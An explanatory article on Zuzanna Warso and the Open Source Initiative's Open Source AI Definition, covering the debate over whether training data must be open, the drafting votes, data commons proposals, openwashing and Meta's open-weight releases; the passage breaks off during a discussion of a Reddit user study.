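# Zuzanna Warso on open-source AI, openwashing and the openness of training data

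## What was the Open Source AI Definition meant to settle, and what part did Warso play?

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is a standard for deciding whether an AI system counts as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit founded in 1998, publishes it and also maintains the Open Source Definition, the equivalent standard for software. The Open Source Initiative (2024) announced version 1.0 on 28 October 2024, after two years of work. The most contentious issue in the drafting was training data, the text, images and other material from which a model learns. The OSI decided that developers must describe this data in detail but need not share it. Zuzanna Warso, who took part in the OSI's discussions, argued that openness in AI must extend to the data itself.

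As of 2026, Warso is director of research at Open Future, a non-profit think tank that Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski founded in 2020 as a foundation under Dutch law. According to her Open Future staff profile, *Zuzanna Warso*, she holds a doctorate in international law and spent more than eight years at Poland's Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights. Her work has moved towards the European Union's industrial policy for AI. In June 2026 she became the think tank's representative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which has 174 members and advises the European Commission on implementing the act (Open Future, 2026).

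The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wanted to settle the meaning of a term that companies were using as they liked. In early 2024, MIT Technology Review's *The tech industry can’t agree on what open-source AI means* reported that Meta called its Llama 2 model open source although the licence restricted what users could do with it, while Google called its Gemma models only "open". In its later report on the process, the OSI said it had also worried that EU regulators would write their own definition without asking the community. It first proposed to finish in 2025, but its partners thought that too slow, so the board set a deadline of October 2024.

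The board also set two conditions. Developers, deployers, end users and people affected by AI decisions all had to support the text, and it had to come with examples of existing systems that met it. The second condition mattered to the argument about data because it ruled out any definition so strict that no working model could meet it.

### Why AI has no exact counterpart to source code

Programmers write software as source code, which a computer then translates into something it can run. Anyone with the source code can read it, change it and rebuild the program. The Open Source Definition therefore requires source code, which must be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", so a developer cannot comply by publishing a version that nobody could work with. From 2022 on, the OSI's top objective was to work out what this clause means for AI.

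The difficulty is that developers don't write a language model's behaviour line by line. They collect data, clean it with code, and run more code that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output fits the data. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, told MIT Technology Review that a person might need any of the data, code or numbers, depending on their goal.

The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers produced by training. Together with the model's architecture and the code for running it (inference code), they let users run the model on their own hardware. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning doesn't require the original training data, and a large community of developers has adapted Llama 2 this way. But examining the weights reveals little about why the model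 gives a particular answer.

Training code shows how the developer arrived at those numbers, including the settings, and lets a user repeat the procedure on other data. Before training, data-processing code removes duplicates, filters out unwanted documents and splits text into the small units a model takes in. A user who reads this code can see what kinds of material the developer discarded and can apply the same filters to a new collection.

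A user who has the training data can search it for a person's private details, a copyrighted novel, or questions from a test on which the model later scored well. They can also remove something and retrain the model, if they can pay for the computing.

What counts as the source code of an AI model therefore depends on what one means by modifying it. Someone who wants a chatbot to write in the style of a law firm would naturally start from the weights and find the original data a burden. But to check whether a medical model was trained on data from enough patients over seventy, and to correct it if not, a person can do little with the weights unless they also have a good account of the data.

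### The four freedoms and the preferred form

The OSI started from less disputed ground. The free software movement had long defined a free program by four freedoms, and participants at workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa in late 2023 adapted them to AI. In the wording that the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* gives in its second release candidate, an open source AI system comes with the freedom to:

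- use it for any purpose, without asking permission;
- study how it works and inspect its components;
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- share it with others, with or without modifications, for any purpose.

A person can exercise these freedoms only with access to the "preferred form" for making modifications. The definition lists what that form includes, and most of the dispute was about this list.

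The OSI also declared some questions out of scope, including whether a system is ethical, trustworthy or responsible. Maffulli said that judging what people do with software was not the OSI's job. Warso disagreed in the same article. She called the idea that technology is neutral a myth, and suspected that the open source movement needed this myth to hold its loose coalition together.

### From webinars to working groups

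Open Future was involved early. Tarkowski appeared on the OSI's podcast and on one of its panels in 2022, and in September 2023 he and Warso gave a talk in a webinar series that the OSI ran to prepare the definition. Open Future's *Talk on Commons-based AI dataset governance for OSI* (2023) presents the talk as part of the think tank's participation in the OSI's effort, and says that strong standards for data sharing should be part of any community standard for open source AI. Tarkowski and Warso proposed four principles, which the OSI's *Commons-based data governance* summarises: share data as openly as possible, respect the decisions of the people who created the data or whom it describes, keep datasets sustainable and reward contributors fairly, and protect the shared data from pollution and bias. The second principle limits the first, so the proposal did not require all data to be published.

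By early 2024 the OSI had gathered a group of about 70 researchers, lawyers, policymakers, activists and representatives of companies including Meta, Google and Amazon. Smaller working groups then examined four systems. *Report on working group recommendations*, a forum post from March 2024, and the discussion beneath it explain why these four were chosen. Pythia is an open science project under a permissive licence. BLOOM, also a scientific project, published many details but under a restrictive licence. Llama 2 is a commercial product with a restrictive licence and little published science. OpenCV, a computer vision library, represented machine learning outside generative AI. Each group included one or two people who had built or advised on the system in question, so two Meta employees sat in the Llama 2 group.

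### The vote on training data

The groups marked which components on a list a person needs to use, study, modify or share the system. The organisers added up these votes across all groups and all four freedoms, then compared each component's total with μ, the mean number of votes per component. The Open Source Initiative's *Mer Joyce*, a profile of the consultant who led the process, gives the thresholds. A total above 2μ meant "required", 1.5μ to 2μ meant "likely required", μ to 1.5μ meant "maybe required", 0.5μ to μ meant "likely not required", and below 0.5μ meant "not required".

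Suppose six components receive 120 votes in total, so μ is 20. The third column below gives their labels. The last column gives the labels if the list had also included two items that received no votes. Adding them lowers μ to 15 and changes two labels, even though the votes are the same.

| Component | Votes | Label if μ = 20 | Label if μ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | required | required |
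| B | 32 | likely required | required |
| C | 24 | maybe required | likely required |
| D | 12 | likely not required | likely not required |
| E | 6 | not required | not required |
| F | 2 | not required | not required |

The rule thus measured each component's popularity relative to the other components on the list. It also favoured components that serve all four freedoms. A component that every voter thought essential for studying a system, but irrelevant to the other three freedoms, would have received only a quarter of the possible votes.

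Training datasets were rated "maybe required", below data-processing code ("likely required") and weights, architecture, inference code and training code (all "required"). In draft 0.0.6, of March 2024, the OSI required only components rated "likely required" or higher, which left the datasets out. Joyce's team pointed to a large drop in votes at that cutoff. In its final report, the OSI calls the cutoff arbitrary and describes it as a hypothesis to test.

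In September 2024, a participant with the username samj challenged the vote count in the forum thread below the Open Source Initiative's *We heard you*. The OSI had counted 20 votes for training datasets, 13 of them for studying and 6 for modifying, but samj counted 28. Members of the Llama 2 group had been able to cast a vote of −1 against a component, while members of the other three groups had not. The OSI called this an oversight, removed the negative votes and reported that the results stayed the same.

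That seems right, but only narrowly. The totals samj published average 19.6 votes over 27 items, so "likely required" began at 29.4, and training datasets fell short with 28. But samj noted that counting training and testing data as one item would add four votes. By the same arithmetic, the merged item would pass the threshold and enter the definition. Because the result depends on how someone divided the list, it is weak evidence of what practitioners think they need.

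Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist in the Llama 2 group who had voted to require the data, wrote in the thread that there had never been a consensus and that opinion had split about evenly. Maffulli agreed that the results did not represent a consensus. Zacchiroli regarded leaving out the requirement as a political decision that the OSI was entitled to make, which is probably the fairest description.

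### What version 1.0 demands

Version 1.0 sets requirements for three elements, including the weights and the code. Developers must release the weights under OSI-approved terms and the complete source code for training and running the system under OSI-approved licences. The code must fully specify how they processed and filtered the data and how they carried out the training.

For data the requirement is "data information": enough detail that a skilled person could build "a substantially equivalent system". An earlier draft had added "using the same or similar data". According to the text of version 1.0 from the Open Source Initiative, data information has three parts:

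1. a complete description of all the training data, including data the developer cannot share, which covers where it came from, its scope and characteristics, how the developer obtained, selected and labelled it, and how they processed and filtered it;
2. a list of all publicly available training data, and where to find it;
3. a list of all training data obtainable from third parties, and where to get it, including for a fee.

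The developer of a model trained on Wikipedia, a commercial news archive and one hospital's records would have to say where to download the Wikipedia text, name the archive and its seller, and describe the hospital records without releasing any. The definition does not limit the share of data that can be treated like the hospital records, and it sets no test for when two systems are "substantially equivalent".

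The definition is still much stricter than common practice. It requires "open source weights" to come with the code and data information behind them. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, does not qualify without that code and information, however permissive its licence.

### Which systems passed

Between May and July 2024, volunteers checked AI systems against drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8. The OSI wanted to know whether a definition that did not require developers to share datasets would admit Pythia, whose training set was the subject of a lawsuit in the United States, and still exclude models such as Llama 2 and Grok, and the checks showed that it would.

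| Outcome | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (AI2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would pass with a different licence | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed for lack of required components | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

These results are not certifications. Most reviewers could not find the documents they needed and never reached a conclusion. LLM360 assessed its own models, and three of Pythia's four reviewers worked at EleutherAI, which made Pythia. The assessment of Falcon also changed. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, an earlier post by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), Falcon failed because its makers did not share data information, but the only problem identified in the final report is its licence. The OSI took its volunteers' difficulties as a reason to keep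 certifying licences, as it does for software, rather than individual AI systems.

### Warso's share of the work

Warso shares credit with Tarkowski for two contributions, the 2023 talk and a March 2024 white paper, *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024). The white paper expanded the four principles to six and proposed treating training datasets as a commons, a shared resource under common rules that protect it from capture by commercial interests. In her own comments to MIT Technology Review that month, Warso said that those who care about openness "should also care about the openness of the data".

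Warso is not listed among the 32 members of the working groups or the reviewers who checked the systems. She also did not attend the workshop on training data that the OSI held in Paris on 10 and 11 October 2024, less than three weeks before the definition's release. Tarkowski and Keller represented Open Future there. Tarkowski had drafted the paper under discussion, which came out under his name in *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025). The OSI's lists are incomplete because it did not publish the names of those who attended the 2023 workshops, and anyone could join its forum and online meetings. On the available record, Warso was a participant and a public critic but did not help draft the definition.

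## Must training data be open for an AI system to count as open source?

Warso argued for open training data to MIT Technology Review in March 2024, seven months before the OSI finished its definition. She accepted that developers may be able to modify a model without its original data, but said that withholding a key ingredient was not really in the spirit of open source. She doubted that anyone could truly exercise the freedom to study a model without knowing what information went into it. She also described openness as a way to challenge concentrations of power, and argued that data mattered even more if the definition was meant to help do that.

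These arguments support different demands. Data transparency, meaning a good description of the data, lets people learn what went into a model. Loosening a large company's hold on valuable data would require data openness, which means releasing the data itself. Version 1.0 of the OSAID requires only a description, so it partly addresses Warso's concern about whether people can study AI systems but does little about her concern over corporate power.

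### Modifying a model without its data

Roman Shaposhnik, who runs the AI company Ainekko and took part in the OSI process, told MIT Technology Review that a model as widely adapted as Llama 2 had to be called something: "Is it half-open? Is it ajar?" Fine-tuning shows that people can do a lot with a model without its training data, as Warso had already granted, but a model can be useful without being open source.

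The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has a stronger reply in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, which rejects the comparison between training data and source code. Programmers can reliably rebuild a program from its source code, but even a model's creators struggle to repeat its training. The OSI concludes that data is important for studying a model but is not necessarily what practitioners use to modify one.

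Many changes to an AI system can be made without its original training data, but not all. Suppose a coding assistant keeps suggesting an insecure method that it learned from its developer's private archive of old programs. Fine-tuning may suppress these suggestions. Outsiders can also follow the OSI's suggestion and train a new model without the private data. But they can't remove the bad programs and keep the good ones, as the original developer can. Outsiders therefore don't have the same ability as the original developer to build their own version of the system, which the OSI says open source should give everyone.

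The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is also less firm on this point than it first appears. Its *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* calls it an error to equate training data with source code, yet lists "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form for modifying a system. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) go further than Warso did, arguing that code and weights, without documentation and training data, are not enough to secure the freedoms to use, study, modify and share. This seems too strong for use and sharing, since anyone can run a model or pass it on without seeing its data.

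### What a description leaves out

Warso's argument about studying AI systems is harder to answer. The OSI calls openly licensed data "the best way to enable users to study the system". Where developers can't share data, the OSI asks for enough detail that users can understand the system's biases. Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist who had voted to require the data, told MIT Technology Review that he regarded a full description of it as the bare minimum.

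A description of a dataset contains only what its writer thought to check. LAION, a dataset of public web content that became central to training image models, included links to illegal material. Outsiders could discover this because they had access to the dataset. A developer who hadn't noticed the links could have written a long and honest description without mentioning them. Tarkowski and Warso use the case to show how badly people have governed public data. It supports their point too, because anyone who downloaded LAION also got the links.

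### Data that developers can't lawfully publish

The most serious objection to an open-data requirement is that it would often be illegal to comply. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives several reasons:

- Patients may agree to let developers train a medical model on their records without agreeing to publication.
- EU copyright law has exceptions that allow training on protected works, but these don't include a right to redistribute the works.
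- Copyright differs between countries. The OSI's example is Italy, which claims a state copyright over Michelangelo's *David*.
- Large datasets inevitably contain some copyrighted material, and the OSI doesn't think that finding it should cost a model its open source status.

In its FAQ, the OSI also cites Indigenous knowledge, which communities often protect under rules that don't fit open licences. Even describing training data can carry legal risk. Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, told MIT Technology Review that uncertainty about copyright makes developers wary of being open about their data at all.

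All this justifies an exception for data that the law protects, but not for data that a developer could lawfully release. Several participants proposed rules in between, though version 1.0 contains none of them. Shaposhnik suggested that companies release the open part of their data, such as Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl, so that others could build a reasonable approximation of the model. In the forum thread *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, one participant proposed requiring the datasets but accepting any that are publicly available. Another liked the idea but warned that it wouldn't give third parties the right to redistribute the data, since Common Crawl relies on the American doctrine of fair use, which doesn't carry over well to other countries. A third replied that Japanese law had permitted training on such material since 2009. *Welcome diverse approaches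 to training data* would have allowed proprietary data only if users also received the right and the means to change the system to use open data alone.

### Would open data spread power?

The first of two objections to Warso's argument about power is that there isn't enough open data. The OSI says strictly requiring open training data would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche, even smaller than open source's niche in software, while proprietary developers kept training on everything they could get. If so, the requirement would hurt the competitors Warso hoped openness would help.

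The OSI gives no figure for how tiny the niche would be. In 2025 it reported that the supply of open datasets was growing, citing EleutherAI's Common Pile, and said that the research institute AI2 was developing its OLMo models "entirely on open datasets". However, Tarkowski and Warso note that not everything in Dolma, the dataset AI2 built for OLMo, is openly available. A dataset that anyone can download may also contain works that nobody has licensed for reuse. OLMo is good evidence that a developer can publish its training data, but weaker evidence that openly licensed material is enough to train a model.

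The other objection is that training the most advanced models takes so much data and computing power that smaller players face barriers however open the models are. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, argued this in the same MIT Technology Review article, and Paris and colleagues make a similar point about the few actors with enough resources. The objection seems right, but it applies only to the hope that open data would be enough by itself. A university that can't afford to train a frontier model can still search the data for errors or train a small model on part of it.

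Tarkowski and Warso also concede that sharing can increase concentrated power as well as challenge it, because those with the most resources gain the most from whatever is free. They build on what Keller and Tarkowski had called the "Paradox of Open". If every dataset were open to all, the companies with the largest data centres could do the most with them. Warso's argument about power therefore can't rest on publishing data alone, and the proposal she developed with Tarkowski goes beyond publication.

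### Is ethics out of scope?

Warso also objected that the OSI treated ethics as out of scope, as if technology were neutral. The OSI answers that its definition does not hinder responsible development, and that responsible AI is a separate conversation. A practical argument supports this position. Some developers use Responsible AI Licenses, which forbid particular uses and so conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose. Danish Contractor, who helped create these licences, and colleagues found them on 28% of models on the platform Hugging Face. If the OSI allowed such licences, it would have to decide which prohibitions were acceptable.

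On data, though, the OSI has already made ethical choices. It says it wants open source AI to exist in medicine, where people have a right to control their most sensitive information, and it allows for knowledge that Indigenous communities don't want to release. These are judgements about whose interests outweigh openness. Warso is right that the OSI can't avoid them, but her objection also weakens any demand to publish everything, because the people described in the data have interests too.

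### Data governed as a commons

Tarkowski and Warso's answer was to govern training data as a commons, under the six principles of their March 2024 white paper:

1. Share as much as possible while keeping necessary restrictions.
2. Be transparent about the data and document it.
3. Respect the choices of the people whom the data describes and of those who created the content.
4. Protect the commons, including through fair pay and working conditions and by making companies that profit from shared data give something back.
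5. Ensure the quality of the dataset, by addressing bias and by separating human work from AI output.
6. Establish trusted institutions to look after the data, and involve the communities concerned.

Documentation and trusted institutions are the main additions to the four principles of their 2023 talk. The authors want every dataset to be transparent, and call this a condition of meaningful openness in AI. How widely a dataset should be shared depends on what is in it. They give an example for each of four common situations:

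| | Open to anyone | Gated access |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Common Voice (voice recordings) | UK Biobank (biomedical data) |
| Non-personal data | Wikipedia and its sister projects | HathiTrust (library collections) |

One of their examples of the first principle is Findata, the Finnish authority that makes health data available for research and other secondary uses. A researcher with a Findata permit works with the data in aggregated form inside Kapseli, a secure computing environment, and sees only what the stated purpose requires. Suppose a team builds a model this way to predict hospital readmissions. It can't publish the records, so the model would fail a strict open-data test. But a second team could apply for the same data and check the first team's work, which it couldn't do with only a description of the data.

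The drawback of gated access is that someone has to decide who can use the data. Open source licences let anyone use software for any purpose without asking, but Findata's applicants must request access and state their purpose. Tarkowski and Warso say that gated access can be combined with open licensing and need not exclude any user in advance. That may be true of a simple registration form, but it is hard to see how it could be true of health records. Their principles describe well how to share sensitive data responsibly, but they don't settle whether a model built on gated data counts as open source.

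### Open Future's verdict on version 1.0

Four days after the OSI released the definition, Tarkowski and Keller wrote in Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) that leaving out an open-data requirement was the correct choice from the perspective of AI developers. Open resources lack the volume and diversity to train large models, and developers had said during the process that their preferred ways of modifying a system didn't depend on open data. Tarkowski and Keller also doubted that a standard for developers' freedoms was the right tool for getting more data released. They argued that this depends on whether people hold plenty of material that they could share openly but don't.

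They still thought the OSI had chosen the wrong name. They argued that, of all the components of an AI system, training datasets best fit the word "source". They would have kept "open source" for systems whose training data is also available under open licences, and found another term for those that meet version 1.0. They compared systems that meet version 1.0 to what many observers call open-weight models, which slightly understates the definition's requirements, because version 1.0 also requires the training code and data information.

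Warso didn't sign this analysis, so we can only infer how far she agreed with it. She and her colleagues seem to hold similar views on what should be called open source. Their claim that data is the source of an AI system resembles her remark about a key ingredient, and both imply that a model without open data is less than open source. They differ in whose interests they put first. Tarkowski and Keller endorsed the OSI's choice only from the developers' perspective, while Warso had argued from the public's interest in studying models and limiting corporate power. She could probably have accepted their verdict without giving up anything she said in March. If anything, their rule for what counts as open source is stricter than the commons principles, because it would exclude the Finnish readmissions model however well Findata governed the records.

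### A threshold or a ladder

Tarkowski and Keller thought a tiered standard would resolve the dispute most easily. Their example was the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which Tarkowski describes further in his January 2025 paper with the OSI. It has three classes:

| Class | Description of the data | Open datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Open Model | required | not required |
| Open Tooling | required | not required |
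| Open Science | required | required |

Critics say such schemes make openwashing easier. Google shares no training data for its Gemma models, yet Gemma could qualify for a lower class, and Google could then advertise it as meeting an openness standard. The OSI prefers a single threshold. Maffulli compared this to software, where Linux and BSD use different kinds of licence but both count as open source. Lawmakers who give open source special treatment also need to know which systems qualify. Paris and colleagues, by contrast, find a yes-or-no definition too limiting for systems with so many parts.

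The two approaches can work together. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) proposes that the EU fund only projects that meet the OSAID, and reward deeper openness through the Model Openness Framework and the Digital Public Goods Alliance's AI standard. The OSI has said that its baseline doesn't prevent others from demanding more. But under this arrangement, systems without open data can still be called "open source", which Tarkowski and Keller wanted to avoid.

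### How the OSI's account of data has changed

The January 2025 paper left the definition alone and turned to the supply of data. Tarkowski called for two shifts: from open data alone to a wider range of data commons, and from the needs of AI developers to those of everyone with a stake in the data. He proposed work in six areas:

- preparing data and recording its origin;
- letting rights holders signal their preferences;
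- supporting institutions that look after data;
- reducing environmental costs;
- returning value to contributors;
- changing public policy.

Much of this comes from the 2024 white paper, and Tarkowski repeats its central claim about the benefits of a commons almost word for word. Warso's ideas thus reached a paper that the OSI co-published, but as a programme for sharing data and not as a condition for calling a system open source. Tarkowski acknowledges that few data commons have succeeded in practice, that fewer have grown large, and that little separates gated sharing from closed ownership.

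The OSI has begun to describe its requirement in stronger terms. Its 2025 conference report lists "the complete training data" among the things developers must provide, or detailed information where they can't distribute it. In *Data is the key to Open Source AI*, a talk given about a year after the release, Maffulli described the requirement as "Full dataset (unless legally impossible)". The FAQ likewise states that developers must share any openly licensed data they use.

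Maffulli's rule goes beyond the text of version 1.0. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 million repair manuals that it wrote itself and has never published. No law stops the company from releasing them, so Maffulli's rule would require it to. The definition requires only a complete description of the data and lists of the data that others can already get, which would not include these manuals. A company that wanted to keep them private could cite the text, which would presumably take precedence because the OSI never added the stricter rule to the definition. Adding it would meet much of what Warso asked for while keeping the exception for patient records.

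The OSI has not yet done so. A year after the release, FOSS Force (2025) reported that the critics Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens remained unconvinced, and listed the missing open-data requirement among the main complaints. In 2026 the OSI started a two-year fellowship with Duke University, whose workshops are to explore "potential updates or revisions" to the definition, according to the OSI's *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week*. That autumn it also held the first of a series of small meetings on the definition's future, whose participants may not reveal who said what. One was scheduled for Raleigh on 21 October and another for Barcelona on 27 October, according to the OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

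Version 1.0 was still the definition on the Open Source Initiative (OSI) website on 1 December 2026, when the OSI published *ATO 2026* (2026). Any revision that required more data would also need licences suited to data, which remain unsettled. RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026), an analyst firm's account of that year's main open source conference, found no consensus on data licences, or even on which organisation should decide on them.

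## What is openwashing, and why would a company release weights but not data?

Openwashing means presenting a product as open source, or as open, while withholding what openness requires. People disagree about what that is, so critics use the word for three different complaints.

One openwashing complaint is that a developer publishes a model's weights and calls the model open source, but the licence limits who may use it or for what. The Open Source Definition rules out such limits, so anyone can check this complaint by reading the licence. Meta's Llama 2 is the best-known example.

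Openwashing can also mean calling a model open source while withholding its training data and code. The problem is then largely the label, since "open-weight" would describe the same release accurately. In an extreme case from August 2025, the Swiss company Proton called its AI assistant Lumo open source, although the European Open Source AI Index, a database run by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, found nothing open about it.

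The third complaint is that a standard is too lax. In their analysis of the finished OSAID, Open Future's Tarkowski and Keller reported that open-data advocates regard the definition as a form of openwashing, because it signals that AI can be open while its data stays closed. Tarkowski and Keller didn't make this charge themselves, and thought the OSAID would make corporate openwashing easier to spot. The charge is harder to prove than the other two because it depends on what one thinks openness is for.

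The advocates have since gained some support from governments. On 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers approved a shared vocabulary for AI openness. According to EOLE's *Open source in the AI age*, a forum post from an open source conference, the vocabulary's "open source AI" category lets developers withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. This condition is close to Maffulli's stricter rule.

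### What was wrong with Llama 2?

In Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* (2023), published that August, a few weeks after Llama 2 came out, Tarkowski compared Meta's "open source" label with the terms of the release. Most of the licence read like an ordinary open source licence and let people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model for free. But Meta had added three conditions:

- Users had to follow an acceptable use policy, which ruled out illegal activity, uses that risked death or bodily harm, and deliberate deception.
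- The licence did not extend to companies whose services had more than 700 million users when Llama 2 came out.
- Nobody could use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model.

Tarkowski objected to some of the three more than others. The use policy broke the existing open source standard, but he thought an updated standard might allow such restrictions. He even saw merit in a user cap, which small projects could use to stop the largest companies from exploiting shared resources without giving back. But Meta was one of the largest companies, and was using the cap against its competitors.

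He thought the ban on improving other models would harm research. Developers often collect answers from a strong model and train a weaker one on them. Stanford's Alpaca project had done this by training the first version of Llama on outputs from OpenAI's models. Under Meta's terms, developers could use Llama 2's answers to improve Llama 2 but not a competing open model, so their work would stay within Meta's ecosystem.

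Meta's paper on Llama 2 covered training and safety testing in detail, but its only description of the data was a vague reference to "a new mix of publicly available data". The paper on the original Llama had listed the sources of its training data.

Tarkowski called for a norm of data transparency, but he was explicit that the anti-competitive clauses in Llama 2's licence, not the missing information, disqualified the model as open source. Warso put more weight on data. Five weeks later, in Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023), she and Keller called transparency about data a precondition for even considering whether an AI system is open.

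These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Tarkowski was applying the existing software standard, while Warso and Keller were discussing what openness should mean for AI. But they lead to different conclusions about a model with a permissive licence and undisclosed data. OpenAI released the weights of its GPT OSS models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence, and Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, found that OpenAI disclosed little else. Warso and Keller's objection applies to GPT OSS, although Tarkowski's objection to Llama 2 doesn't. Tarkowski had moved towards Warso's emphasis by November 2024, when he and Keller wanted to reserve "open source" for systems with open data.

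### Why release weights alone?

Warso told MIT Technology Review in March 2024 that companies get an easy publicity win from the term "open source" because many people think well of it. A company can also build an ecosystem around its product by letting other developers reuse and modify it. She compared this to Android, the mobile operating system that Google made open source, securing its place at the centre of the smartphone market. Favourable treatment under the EU's AI Act is a further incentive.

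Data is different because good training data is scarce. Warso said that larger companies have better access to it and are eager to keep that competitive advantage.

Together these incentives favour releasing only the weights. The weights are enough to create an ecosystem, as happened with Llama 2, and often enough to earn good publicity. Publishing the data would add little to either, and it would help competitors train their own models instead of building on the company's. Warso accepted that this made good business sense, but said it looked like companies trying to have their cake and eat it.

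The best evidence for her account comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who told investors that open source software "often becomes an industry standard". Once other companies build on Meta's technology, he said, Meta can more easily integrate innovations into its products. The same article cites an estimate by Harvard economists that open source software has saved companies almost $9 trillion in development costs. This is weaker evidence because it doesn't measure what anyone earned by giving software away.

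Companies may also keep data secret for legal reasons. Tarkowski thought Meta saw its training data as a potential liability, because how companies sourced such data had become highly controversial in the months between the two Llama releases. This concern probably explains Meta's silence about Llama 2's training data better than competition does, because competitors can collect publicly available data themselves, though they may not know how Meta selected and combined it.

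Warso's explanation fits Llama 4 better. Its training data included public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's interactions with Meta's AI assistant, which competitors can't easily get. The distinction matters for policy because if courts settled the copyright questions, companies would have less reason to fear lawsuits but would still want to withhold data that their rivals lack.

### Meta's response to the definition

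While the OSI was drafting the OSAID, a Meta lawyer told MIT Technology Review that the company supported the effort, but Meta rejected the finished definition. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024), a spokesperson said, "There is no single open source AI definition," and added that earlier definitions didn't capture the complexity of current models. Meta said it would keep working with the OSI.

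Tarkowski and Keller took the rejection as a sign that the OSAID was already pressuring companies. Perhaps it was, but the OSI can't stop anyone from using the term "open source", and Meta went on applying it to Llama. The French developer Mistral, which had faced similar criticism, switched to "open weight", according to DataEthics.

Meta has since changed course twice. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights (Fortune, 2026). In August it released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Zuckerberg published an essay that month arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI, and Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026).

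Meta kept that promise on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) uses the more accurate label, "open-weight". According to EOLE, the licence still contains commercial restrictions, so the model would not count as open source even if Meta published all its data. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta also kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

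The October release fits Warso's account of ecosystems. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that people can download the weights from Hugging Face and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) adds that Meta supplied code for running the model efficiently and support for fine-tuning it. These are what a developer needs to build on Meta's work.

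Warso's account explains why a company that releases weights would withhold its data, but not why it would decide to release the weights, or why Meta initially closed Muse Spark. Constellation Research thinks Meta changed its mind because the cost of running AI had surged and business customers wanted more control over their models.

### How open are current models?

The European Open Source AI Index grew out of research by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse. In 2024 they examined 45 generative AI systems and found that many of those described as open source were open-weight at best. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) explain that the index treats openness as a matter of degree, with several components. They say that little about Llama is open except the weights, which they call its "most inscrutable component".

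The European Open Source AI Index aims to include every instruction-tuned generative system that its maker calls "open" or "open source". According to the index's *main-database*, reviewers rate each system as open, partial or closed on 14 criteria and link to their evidence. Five cover the availability of data, weights and code, six cover documentation, and three cover access and licensing.

On 27 August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index ranked 123 systems from most to least open. The table shows where three of them ranked, with details from the index's *Apertus*, *GPT OSS* and *Llama 4* entries as they stood in late 2025.

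| | Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | GPT OSS (OpenAI) | Llama 4 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 2nd | 61st | 86th |
| Training data | released and documented | nothing listed | described in general terms, not released |
| Training code | released | nothing listed | none, only code for running the model |
| Weights | free to download | free to download | available after accepting Meta's licence and giving personal information |
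| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0, weights only | Meta's own licence |

Swiss public universities developed Apertus, and EPFL's announcement of a newer version, *Apertus 1.5*, calls it fully open. The 2025 version still lost marks for having no peer-reviewed paper and no packaged release. Only three of the 14 criteria deal directly with training data, so the individual ratings are a better guide to what Warso cared about than a system's place in the list.

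The index also treats licences differently from the OSAID. A restrictive licence affects one of the index's 14 criteria, but under the OSAID it is enough to disqualify a system. BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM, ranks third in the index, although the OSI's reviewers found that BLOOM would need a different licence to qualify as open source. Most of the systems that passed the OSI's checks also rank high in the index: OLMo is fourth, Amber seventh, Pythia eighth and T5 21st. The exception is LLM360's Crystal, apparently the model that the OSI's volunteers reviewed as CrystalCoder, which is 111th.

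The list gives some support to Warso's account of incentives. Universities and non-profit research groups, which have no dominant product to protect, made all of the top four systems. Meta's MobileLLM, which has fewer than a billion parameters, ranks 17th, well above the company's flagship model. Meta evidently can make an open release, and it seems more willing to do so when less is at stake. Legal risk could also explain this difference if the flagship's larger dataset contains more disputed material.

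### Do users care?

Many people who use these models know what is missing and don't much mind. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own computers. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to sort the posts into 56 topics. They then chose 23 relevant topics and closely analysed 134 of the most discussed posts and 2,270 comments.

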